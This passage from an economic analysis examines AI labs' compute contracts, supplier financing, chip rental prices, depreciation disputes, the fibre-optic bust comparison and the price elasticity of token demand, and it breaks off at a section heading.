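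In November, Oracle said its contract with OpenAI was fully funded and called any media reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This presumably means that Oracle has the money to build what it promised. It still relies on OpenAI to pay for using what Oracle builds.

### What happens when machines get cheaper?

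A contract can fix the number of machines, the price of each machine or the total spend. The choice matters when better chips lower the market rent.

Suppose a lab agrees to spend $11 billion a year, the yearly average of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, when renting a machine costs $5 an hour. That buys 2.2 billion machine-hours a year. The market rent then falls to $2.50. If the contract fixes both the machines and the price, the lab still pays $11 billion for 2.2 billion hours, twice what a new customer would pay. If the contract fixes only the total spend, at market prices, the lab still pays $11 billion but gets 4.4 billion hours. A lab that can leave on 90 days' notice could then rent its original 2.2 billion hours elsewhere for $5.5 billion a year.

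Only a lab that can leave its contract gets a smaller bill. A minimum spend at current prices helps a lab whose customers want more tokens, but not one that has run out of customers.

The leases on specific machines come closest to fixed prices. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums are set in dollars, so the prices under them could be either fixed or current. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts of the financing and lease agreements Anthropic filed with its prospectus are blacked out, including the price of each group of chips. Prices could also rise. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers who lose their own financing may reprice, reduce or delay the capacity they promised.

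Anthropic has kept some choice over which chips it will use. Under Anthropic Direct, it secures data-centre space early but commits to chips later, when it knows better what it needs, so it can install whatever is best value when the building is ready. Each chip lease lasts five years, so it has less freedom once the chips arrive. The commitments for 2028 to 2031 should also bring newer machines than today's, but they tie Anthropic to Google's designs even if another company's chips are cheaper.

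A lab with more machines than it needs might also rent them to someone else. AIStockWire notes that companies leasing data-centre space often resell it as cloud computing. It is unclear whether Anthropic's contracts allow this. Even if they do, Anthropic would most need to resell after a fall in demand for AI, when other companies would also have spare machines and reselling would probably recover the least.

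### Customers can leave much sooner

Anthropic's customers have promised it comparatively little. At the end of June they had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn. That is a little less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, and would cover its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for less than four months.

If a competitor halves its prices, Anthropic's other customers can demand a similar discount or leave within weeks, but its largest minimum spending commitments to cloud providers run until 2033 and 2036. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

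But contracted revenue is a poor forecast of actual revenue. A supermarket with a long lease can be a sound business even though no customer has promised to come back, as long as enough of them usually do. Anthropic also seems, for now, to have too little capacity rather than too much. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

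Anthropic also tries to leave a margin for error. Amodei said in December 2025 that it plans capacity around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it thinks it has about a 90% chance of beating. How much this protects Anthropic depends on the accuracy of its forecast. It has signed most of the contracts in the table since Amodei's statement.

### Suppliers that lend to their customer

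Some suppliers have agreed to help Anthropic pay them. Forlini lists up to $42 billion in potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

Broadcom's financing lets Anthropic defer rent on equipment. An Anthropic subsidiary leases the equipment from Broadcom and owes fees every quarter, but Anthropic can give Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter rather than paying it in cash. If it deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

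This could prevent a missed payment during a temporary cash shortage. It also makes Broadcom a lender to the company that rents its equipment, so a later default would cost Broadcom more.

Google's $20 billion is less dependable. Anthropic can request it until December 2030, but access depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. A revenue shortfall could therefore both make Anthropic need the money and delay it. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets. Amazon releases its $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, so the money should arrive at about the same time as larger bills.

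Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't pay, they would lose the value of their shares and the income from their contracts. That gives them a reason to let Anthropic postpone payments or renegotiate instead of forcing a default.

Amazon has an advantage over most other creditors, who would have to wait for Anthropic to pay them. Anthropic owes Amazon $6.2 billion in older, interest-free loans. When these fall due, Amazon can deduct them from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements, according to Zinner.

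### Where a missed payment lands

The lab's cash and shareholders take the first loss. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay the following year's commitments even if its revenue stopped, provided it could also cover its other costs. Any further loss passes from company to company until it reaches one with enough other money to absorb it.

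Suppose a lab rents machines from a large cloud company for $100 million a year. The cloud company rents the machines from a neocloud for $80 million, and the neocloud owes its lenders $60 million. If the lab stops paying, and the cloud company can rent the machines to other customers for only $50 million, it still owes the neocloud $80 million. It then loses $30 million a year instead of making $20 million. It covers the loss with income from its other businesses, so the neocloud and its lenders lose nothing.

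If the lab had rented directly from the neocloud, the neocloud would have only $50 million to pay its $60 million debt. Once its savings ran out, it would default. Its shareholders could lose everything, and its lenders would have to accept less money or take the machines.

The contracts in this example add up to $240 million a year, but the lab's default reduces what the machines earn by only $50 million. Adding up everyone's commitments therefore overstates the possible loss, though it can still show how many companies depend on the same few customers. AIStockWire found that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion in computing contracts it tracks.

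Google, Amazon and Microsoft could absorb a large loss, and they could use some of the machines for their own AI products. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, for example, is about 19% of the $578 billion in future business that Amazon's cloud division has under contract.

Oracle is more exposed. AIStockWire counts roughly $300 billion in computing contracts for Oracle, all of it from OpenAI, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build. If OpenAI missed a payment, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords. Some of the strain could also reach its suppliers. Morgan Stanley found that Oracle's average time to pay them had risen by 370% in a year, according to 卜 (2026), in *AI版次贷危机的味道*.

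SpaceX carries the risk that Anthropic avoids through the 90-day clause. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't say which costs SpaceX would still have to cover if Anthropic left. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had borrowed $40 billion to buy AI chips. He pointed out that it also earns money from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite service, which could help repay the debt.

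### Who loses on a chip lease?

Lenders are more directly exposed to losses when a company exists only to own chips and lease them to one lab, as in Anthropic's five-year lease of Google's chips. In June, shortly before the deal closed, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described the debt behind that lease as about $31 billion in senior notes and $4.5 billion in junior notes. Holders of senior notes usually recover their money first, and holders of junior notes receive higher interest for accepting more risk. Broadcom's promise to cover part of any loss on the chips applies to the senior notes.

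Suppose Anthropic stopped paying before it had repaid any of the $35.5 billion, and the lenders sold the chips. The losses would depend on the sale price:

| Chips sell for | Total loss | Loss on junior notes | Loss on senior notes, before Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | None |
| $20 billion | $15.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| $10 billion | $25.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $21.0 billion |

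The junior notes make up only 13% of the debt, so they provide little protection, and Broadcom's guarantee matters much more. Broadcom would have to pay when used chips were cheap, and customers would probably be ordering fewer new chips then too. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt of this kind at $71 billion and says Broadcom supports about $30 billion of it, so investors in much of the rest may have no such guarantee.

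Some of these losses could reach people who have never directly invested in AI. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the lease. According to 卜, Apollo's insurance subsidiary, Athene, raises money by selling annuities to retirees and invests some of it in deals like this one. Athene owes the retirees their income whatever happens to the chips, so its own capital would absorb the loss first. Morgan Stanley also helped arrange the deal and lent money to some of the investors in it. If they couldn't repay those loans, the bank would bear part of the loss.

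Investors can't easily see these risks in company accounts. Morgan Stanley estimated that large cloud companies and Nvidia had about $1.8 trillion in commitments outside their balance sheets. About $982 billion was for purchases, which normally become liabilities only when the goods arrive, and $822 billion was for leases that hadn't started. Most of these companies have large profits and will use much of what they buy, so the $1.8 trillion is not an estimate of the amount at risk.

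### Lenders are already more cautious

Weaker borrowers are finding it harder to raise money. In October, Morgan Stanley's strategists expected the four largest cloud companies to keep investing as planned but thought companies with lower credit ratings might have to spend less or pledge assets to get loans, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026).

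CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15% a year in November, Patience reported. Suppose an investor could earn 4% safely and would recover 40% of the money if CoreWeave defaulted. Over one year, a 15% yield would compensate the investor for a default risk of about 15%. The true risk may be lower, because investors usually want extra return for taking risk. But a neocloud that borrows at that rate must charge high rents to make a profit.

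Nvidia has become more careful as well. It said in November that it would be "disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds. Its commitments will apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and its machines are running. This protects Nvidia from paying for data centres that are never finished, but leaves other lenders with the risk during construction.

Musk went further in October, writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies that depended on AI data centres alone. He had an interest in the claim, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds for customers. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) agreed with him and predicted that lenders to failed neoclouds would recover most of their money from sites with electricity connections, because the chips lose value faster than the companies repay their loans. A lender whose only security is chips would then be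 much worse off than one with a claim on the site.

Tighter credit could threaten Anthropic's suppliers but also reduce its commitments. If demand for AI fell and lenders withdrew, suppliers such as Nscale might be unable to finance their data centres, in which case Anthropic would no longer have to pay them for capacity it didn't need. But if lenders withdrew while demand for Claude was still growing, Anthropic would have to replace that capacity when machines were scarce, probably at higher rents. It would also still be bound by its take-or-pay contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

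## Have chips and data centres bought earlier lost value?

A long contract hurts a lab when the same machines, or better ones, would cost it less today. Older chips should get cheaper to rent as newer ones arrive, and between 2023 and late 2025 they did. For most of 2026 their rents rose, even though token prices were falling. Some rents started to fall again in November.

### What an older chip should rent for

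Suppose anyone can rent a new chip for $5 an hour and make 14.4 million tokens with it, as in the earlier example. An older chip makes 3.6 million. A customer who can get 14.4 million tokens for $5 won't pay more than $1.25 for a quarter as many, so the most the older chip can earn is:

rent of older chip = rent of new chip × (older chip's throughput ÷ new chip's throughput)

What the owner paid for the older chip doesn't enter into it, and neither does the rent a lab has promised.

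An owner will keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of power and upkeep. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. A chip with the same running costs that rents for $1.25 an hour still earns $0.85 an hour after those costs. With new chips renting for $5 an hour, the old chip's rent would fall to $0.40, the point at which it no longer covers more than its running costs, only once new chips produced 12.5 times as much.

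Obsolete chips therefore stay on the market and hold prices down. If there are more chips than customers need, competition can push the price of tokens down to the older chip's running cost, which is $0.40 for 3.6 million tokens, or about 11 cents per million. At that price, the new chip earns only $1.60 an hour instead of $5.

Owners may replace working chips sooner if electricity is scarce. Suppose a new chip uses as much power as two older ones. The two older chips together earn $2.50 an hour, while the new one would earn $5. Replacing them makes sense if buying and financing the new chip costs less than the extra $2.50 an hour.

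*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that companies rarely move a rack once they have installed it, so in practice, when a contract ends, the owner and the customer negotiate a price for the rack's future hours. The owner's alternative is to leave the rack idle, which sets the minimum price. The maximum is what it would cost the customer to produce the same hours itself.

### H100 rents since 2023

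The H100 has the longest record of any recent AI chip. The table combines figures from Zeoli, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | Rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8.00 | Market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term (spot) |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term (spot) |
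| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term (spot) |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Transactions with neoclouds |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Spot rents in September 2026 were still about a quarter below their early 2025 level and about two thirds below the 2023 rate. An H100 bought in 2023 could therefore earn much less than when it was new, but more than it could a year earlier.

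Rents for newer and older chips have also diverged. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) compared advertised prices in October 2024 and November 2026. The median rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023. It fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. Some of the rise in the newest group probably came from adding expensive Blackwell chips to the sample.

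Prices from different indexes are not comparable. The consultancy BCG notes that the indexes can give significantly different prices for the same chip on the same day.

In late November, the older H200 rented for far more than the formula would give. An index from the data provider Ornn put it at $6.53 an hour and the B300 at $10.87, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). If the B300 produced four times as much as the H200, the H200 should have rented for $2.72. Epoch AI's ratings for agents' work, described earlier, suggest that the gap in output is much larger, which would make the H200's expected rent even lower.

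New chips were not freely available, though, so customers couldn't simply choose the better deal. A chip's output also depends on the job. SemiAnalysis says that H100s can offer the best value for training, even where large models run best on the newest racks. A customer with such training work has no reason to discount the H100 as heavily as the formula implies.

### Why rents rose

SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to agents and programming tools such as Claude Code. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few extended them to 2028.

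New machines also became more expensive. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned orders. By the formula, old chips become more valuable when new ones become more expensive. If the new chip's rent rises from $5 to $6, the older chip's rises from $1.25 to $1.50.

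Data centres had little spare space either, so a company that could buy chips might still have had nowhere to install them. BCG reports that only 1% of capacity was vacant and that customers had reserved about 92% of new capacity before it was built.

Limited supply explains only part of the increase in rents. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's inference capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand hadn't grown, that much extra capacity would have pushed rents down sharply. Demand must have grown very quickly, and shortages of memory and space then kept supply from catching up.

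Some of the demand may have been precautionary. SemiAnalysis found that companies holding on-demand machines kept them for fear of not getting them back. BCG cites an estimate that some business customers used as little as 5% of their chips' capacity, though BCG thinks the leading labs use far more. Hoarding makes a shortage worse, but the hoarded machines can return to the market quickly once customers stop worrying about finding more.

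### What a cheap contract is worth

When rents rise, a lab with an older fixed-price contract benefits. Suppose it rented 10,000 H100s for a year at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. By March, a new customer had to pay $2.35. With seven months left, or about 5,110 hours, the lab's contract was worth:

($2.35 − $1.70) × 5,110 hours × 10,000 chips = $33 million

The lab gains this by avoiding a higher rent, so the benefit doesn't appear as income. If its contract lets it sublet the machines, it could also collect the difference in cash. SemiAnalysis had heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting them in early 2026.

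Most of the labs' largest contracts run for several years, so future rents matter more than today's. *Elastic Expectations*, a Citadel Securities note (Flight, 2026), reports that H100 spot rents in mid-July 2026 were about 13% higher than the hourly rate on a 36-month contract. If the contract rate reflected only the average rent that traders expected, and rents fell steadily, they would drop by about 23% over three years, or about 8% a year. The A100's rent fell faster, by about 18% a year from 2020 to 2026.

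### Rising rents and falling token prices

Phillips, writing for Axios, saw the divergence between chip rents and token prices as a sign of growing losses, and expected costs to keep rising because of more expensive borrowing and local opposition to data centres.

In August, Flight read the same pattern more hopefully, as tentative evidence that cheaper tokens were leading customers to use enough extra AI to keep the chips busy. Token prices and chip rents had fallen together in June, which suggested that demand for AI might be weakening. Token prices then dropped 40% by mid-August, but rents recovered.

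Rents for older chips had recovered only partly. Flight cites prices from the prediction market Kalshi, which implied that H100 rents had fallen 41% from their May peak and then risen 20% from their low, leaving them about 29% below the peak. Rent for the newer B200, at $6.17 an hour, had passed its May peak.

High rents also don't prove that selling tokens is profitable. Labs rent chips to train models as well as to serve customers, and they pay some of the rent with investors' money. A lab expecting large profits in five years may bid more for a chip than it can earn today by selling the tokens the chip produces. Flight's evidence is a better measure of how badly customers want chips than of whether the labs can afford them.

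Phillips's argument leaves out throughput, as the earlier worked example showed, but the improvement needed to close the gap in the autumn was very large. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A lab renting at the latest rates would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour for rent to take the same share of its revenue:

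1.48 ÷ 0.51 = 2.9

Cheap cached tokens may explain some of that, because they both add to a machine's output and lower the average price. But a threefold gain in three months is far faster than the improvements in chips and software described earlier. Phillips was probably right that margins were getting worse for capacity rented at those rates.

Much of the labs' capacity is on longer contracts, and the rent on a fixed-price contract didn't rise by 48%. Labs would have paid the higher rents mainly on contracts that came up for renewal and on extra capacity, such as Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter. A new lab without old contracts would have been more exposed to the increase.

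### Rents turn down in November

In late November, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from the technology news site The Information, described a "sudden overhang of supply". *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, relayed the figures and attributed the fall to greater supply and weaker demand. New American export rules had left more chips available in the United States, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced demand from AI companies.

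Short-term rents fell less. In Ornn's index, rents for the B200 fell about 9% and those for the H200 fell 16% from their peaks earlier in the month, while rents for the B300 fell 24% from mid-October. Separate prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) show rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rising again in the last week of November.

A larger fall in long-term rents suggests customers expect chips to be easier to get in future, even if they are still fairly scarce now. Parekh reports that JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

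SpaceX cut its prices early, lowering what it charged smaller customers for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google pay. Elon Musk said that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper and that tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He has an interest in keeping the price of large clusters high.

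Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below Ornn's current price. At that price, they would bring in about $183 million a month, only 6% of the $3.1 billion Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX each month.

It is unclear how much more rented capacity Anthropic will give up. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic executives told analysts its agreement to rent computing capacity from SpaceX would not run past mid-2027. But Musk says Anthropic told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity.

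Other companies also seem to have rented more servers than they need. Brokers told The Information for its December newsletter *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers. If many companies do this at once, they will recover much less of their rent than they would have in the spring.

The fall in rents weakens Flight's case because token prices and rents were again falling together, as in June. But export rules and borrowing costs can lower rents even if customers want just as many tokens. Only a drop in use would show that demand for AI itself had weakened.

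Cheaper chips will eventually reduce the labs' costs, but they make existing fixed-price contracts worth less. Suppose a lab agreed in October to rent 100,000 chips for five years at $5 an hour each, and the going rate fell 35% to $3.25 by December. A rival renting the same number of chips at the new rate would pay about $1.5 billion a year less. If competition brought token prices down to match the rival's costs, the first lab would have to pay the difference out of its margin.

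### Depreciation and Michael Burry's criticism

Companies record a chip's loss of value through depreciation, which spreads its cost over the number of years they expect to use it. The usual method, straight-line depreciation, charges the same amount each year. A $40,000 chip adds $6,667 a year to a company's reported expenses over six years, or $13,333 a year over three. The company has already spent the cash, so the choice of period affects its reported profit but not how much money it has.

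Google and Microsoft lengthened the useful lives they assumed for their hardware from three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half, according to the newsletter coai. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks two or three years is more realistic. He estimates that the longer schedules will understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

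His critics answer that old chips are still working. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* had cited an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used chips lasted one to two years, and three at most. Zeoli traces that claim to a single 2024 post and compares it with records from an American research computing centre. The centre replaced about 0.36% of its 448 A100s a year over 895 days. The annual rate for its 608 H100s was 0.82%, but it had run them for only 146 days.

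A better-known figure, a 9% annual failure rate for H100s, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to training. Engineers can fix many of these by restarting the machine, so the figure greatly overstates how many chips companies have to replace.

Cloud providers have kept chips in service for longer than six years. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, ten years after Nvidia launched them, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years. Stephen Balaban, chief technology officer of the neocloud Lambda, says his company still uses chips that it has fully written off.

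Burry replies that a chip can be fully booked and still earn very little. He compares old chips to planes that airlines keep for the holiday rush, which barely make a profit. The rental formula gives the same result, since a chip with a quarter of the output may run all day for $1.25 an hour.

So how much a chip earns each year matters more than how many years it keeps working. Zeoli calculated the yearly earnings of an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and was in use 70% of the time. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, so it paid for itself before the end of the second year. At the one-year contract rate of March 2026, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years.

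That owner bought during a shortage and charged some of the highest rents on record. A later buyer would have done worse. On Zeoli's assumptions, a $40,000 chip has to rent for an average of $1.49 an hour to recover its price over six years, before interest, or $2.57 over three. Rents fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, which was enough to recover the price over six years but far too little to recover it over three.

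The A100 supports the longer estimate so far. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020. Six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, still roughly three times its running cost. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029. In late 2025, CoreWeave reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts for only 5% less than the original price, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*.

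Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, argued that rents on older chips had weakened Burry's case. That was two weeks before the reports of a 30% to 40% fall in long-term rents. After those reports, Burry wrote that if they were true, the decline had only begun. The high rents of 2026 came during a shortage, so they don't settle whether chips lose value quickly. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that without programming tools such as Claude Code, older chips would have rented for much less, and that even the companies selling compute can't know whether equally valuable uses will keep appearing.

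Few companies have changed their depreciation schedules in response. Amazon shortened the lives of some of its servers from six years to five in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, but that was before Burry made his accusation. Amazon was the only large cloud company to shorten server lives that year.

Straight-line depreciation can overstate profits early in a chip's life, even if the chip does last six years. In its first two years, Zeoli's H100 earned about half its lifetime income, but its owner would record only a third of its cost. A fast-growing company owns mostly young chips, so its profits look better than they will once it stops growing. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash a fleet earns when the fleet grows 50% a year, and 40% when it doesn't grow.

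OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so these charges mainly affect other companies' accounts. But a lease can pass the risk of obsolescence on to the lab. If a lab leases a $40,000 chip for five years at a fixed rent, and the owner depreciates it over six, the owner has only $6,667 left to recover when the lease ends. If the chip becomes obsolete before then, the lab bears the cost, as long as it can pay the rent.

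### Buildings and power connections

Only part of a data centre ages as quickly as its chips. Kshirsagar cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that about 60% of spending on AI infrastructure over five years will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction.

Morgan Stanley's analysts assume a useful life of up to six years for chips and 15 for the buildings. Amazon depreciates buildings over as long as 40 years, according to theCUBE Research. If the $4 billion loses value evenly over 15 years, $2.4 billion remains after six, when the owner has written off all the hardware.

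A power connection may hold its value better than chips or data centre buildings, because the next generation of chips will also need electricity and new connections can take years to arrange. A site bought before connections became scarce could even be worth more than it cost.

The building is less certain to keep its value. DSHR's Blog questions whether data centres now under construction will be able to house Nvidia's next major generation of racks, let alone the seven or so generations that could appear in 15 years. New racks may need different cooling and more power in less space. The owner would then still have a valuable power connection but would have to rebuild much of the data centre.

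### The fibre-optic boom

Sceptics often compare AI data centres with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay cable, expecting internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Some executives spoke of traffic doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year, when it was roughly doubling every year.

Meanwhile, better equipment increased what each cable could carry. In the mid-1990s, a typical long-distance fibre carried one beam of light at 2.5 gigabits a second. By about 2000, new equipment at either end could send 80 colours of light through the same fibre at 10 gigabits a second each, or 320 times as much data. Traffic that doubled every year would have taken more than eight years to fill even the fibres already in use.

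By one widely quoted estimate, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash, and the price of bandwidth had fallen by more than 90%. A company that sold twice as much capacity at a tenth of the old price would have lost 80% of its revenue, but its debts would have stayed the same. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Kshirsagar counts 47 failures among American local carriers between 2000 and 2003.

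Like the new fibre equipment, software that gets more tokens out of existing chips raises every owner's capacity at once. An owner gains only if customers buy the extra output. The labs are in a similar position to companies that signed long leases for bandwidth just before its price collapsed.

Equipment makers also financed their customers' purchases. Lucent had promised $8.1 billion, equal to 24% of its revenue, and eventually wrote off $3.5 billion in loans. In October 2025, Kshirsagar put Nvidia's investments and financing commitments at about $110 billion, or 67% of its revenue over the previous year. That presumably included the $100 billion Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI and later cut to $30 billion. With the smaller investment, the share would fall to about 24%, the same as Lucent's, though Nvidia has made other commitments since.

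The comparison with fibre is weaker on usage. Customers had rented nearly all the available AI chips in early 2026, while most fibre had never carried any traffic. Even after the falls in November, H100s cost more to rent than at their low point a year earlier. A glut could still develop in 2027, but chip rental prices had not fallen by anything like the 90% that bandwidth prices did.

Chips and fibre also age differently. After the telecoms bust, new owners bought fibre cheaply and could use it for decades. Kshirsagar argues that three-year-old chips from a failed AI company would be much less useful to a newcomer whose rivals had the latest ones. Chips also cost more to run than fibre, so owners will eventually scrap them, which limits how long a glut can last. A lab with a five-year lease may still have to pay rent on a chip that is no longer worth the electricity it uses.

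## Do lower prices raise or reduce total spending on AI?

Price cuts raise the labs' revenue only if customers buy enough extra tokens to outweigh the lower price. Customers bought far more tokens in 2026, partly because of new models and agents that would have attracted them even at the old prices. But from August, after OpenAI and Anthropic began cutting prices, American businesses on Ramp's platform barely increased their spending, even though their token use kept growing.

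### Price elasticity

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy for each 1% fall in price. If the elasticity is the same at every price, a price change has this effect on revenue:

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

| Elasticity | Tokens bought after the price halves | Revenue after the price halves | Revenue after the price falls tenfold |
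|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% of the old amount | 71% of the old amount | 32% of the old amount |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283% | 141% | 316% |

Lower prices raise total spending on AI only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. At exactly 1, customers buy twice as many tokens when the price halves, so revenue stays the same. Small differences from 1 matter when prices fall a long way. After a tenfold fall, an elasticity of 0.9 leaves the seller with 79% of its old revenue, while 1.1 gives it 126%.

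In the worked example of a lab with a $100 million compute bill, the price fell by 60% and customers bought three times as many tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. The lab could have covered its bill with an elasticity of 0.24, because it had planned for revenue of twice the bill. A lab with a thinner margin would need an elasticity closer to 1.

### What Jevons claimed about coal

Jevons argued in 1865 that steam engines that burned less coal for the same work had led Britain to burn more coal in total. Steam power became so much cheaper that people found many new uses for it. In AI, computing capacity corresponds to coal, and tokens correspond to the work the engine does.

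Suppose better software halves the chip time each token needs, and a lab halves its price to match. If customers then buy 60% more tokens, they use 20% less chip time and spend 20% less money. Token use rises at any elasticity above zero, but Jevons claimed that total use of coal would rise, and the equivalent of coal here is chip time. Chip time and spending rise only if customers buy more than twice as many tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives this condition as an elasticity above 1 in a competitive market where price equals cost.

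When a lab cuts its price by accepting a lower margin, its chip use can rise while its revenue falls. Suppose the price halves but each token needs as much chip time as before. If customers then buy 60% more tokens, the lab uses 60% more chip time and earns 20% less. So the high chip rents of autumn 2026 are compatible with an elasticity well below 1.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

Vercel, a company whose AI Gateway passes customers' requests to many labs' models, publishes monthly figures on their use. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that customers used 59% more tokens in July than in June and spent 37% more. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, the elasticity would be:

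log(1.59) ÷ −log(0.864) = 3.2

An elasticity that high would mean that lower prices raise total spending on AI, which would favour the labs. But Vercel's customers also used many more tokens when prices were not falling. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) covers May, and its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) covers June.

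| Month in 2026 | Tokens | Average price | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | +20% | Almost +20% | +43% |
| June | +29% | Roughly flat | +27% |
| July | +59% | −13.6% | +37% |

In May, customers paid almost 20% more per token and still bought 20% more tokens. Over the three months, token use grew about 2.5-fold, while the average price ended close to where it started. Some of this growth probably came from new customers joining Vercel, so it is a poor guide to how fast the whole market grew.

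Estimating the elasticity for July requires guessing how much token use would have grown at June's prices. If it would have grown by 29%, as it did in June, the remaining growth implies an elasticity of about 1.4. If it would have grown by more than 37%, the elasticity was below 1.

Even this calculation assumes that customers faced lower prices, but according to Vercel's figures, they mostly didn't. If customers had used the same mix of models in July as in June, the average price would have stayed almost flat. It fell because they did more of their work on cheap models. For example, OpenAI's average price dropped by 42% because 85% of its additional tokens went to GPT-5-Nano. Vercel also values every request at the list price, so its figures leave out any private discounts.

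A new model can increase use by itself. The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and within the month its token volume on Vercel had more than quadrupled. Use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly, so nearly all of the extra demand was new to the lab. Kimi K3 cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, which suggests customers chose it for its capabilities.

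The number of users has grown too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled. A lab cannot predict from any of this growth how its revenue will change if it lowers its prices again.

### Agents use more tokens for each task

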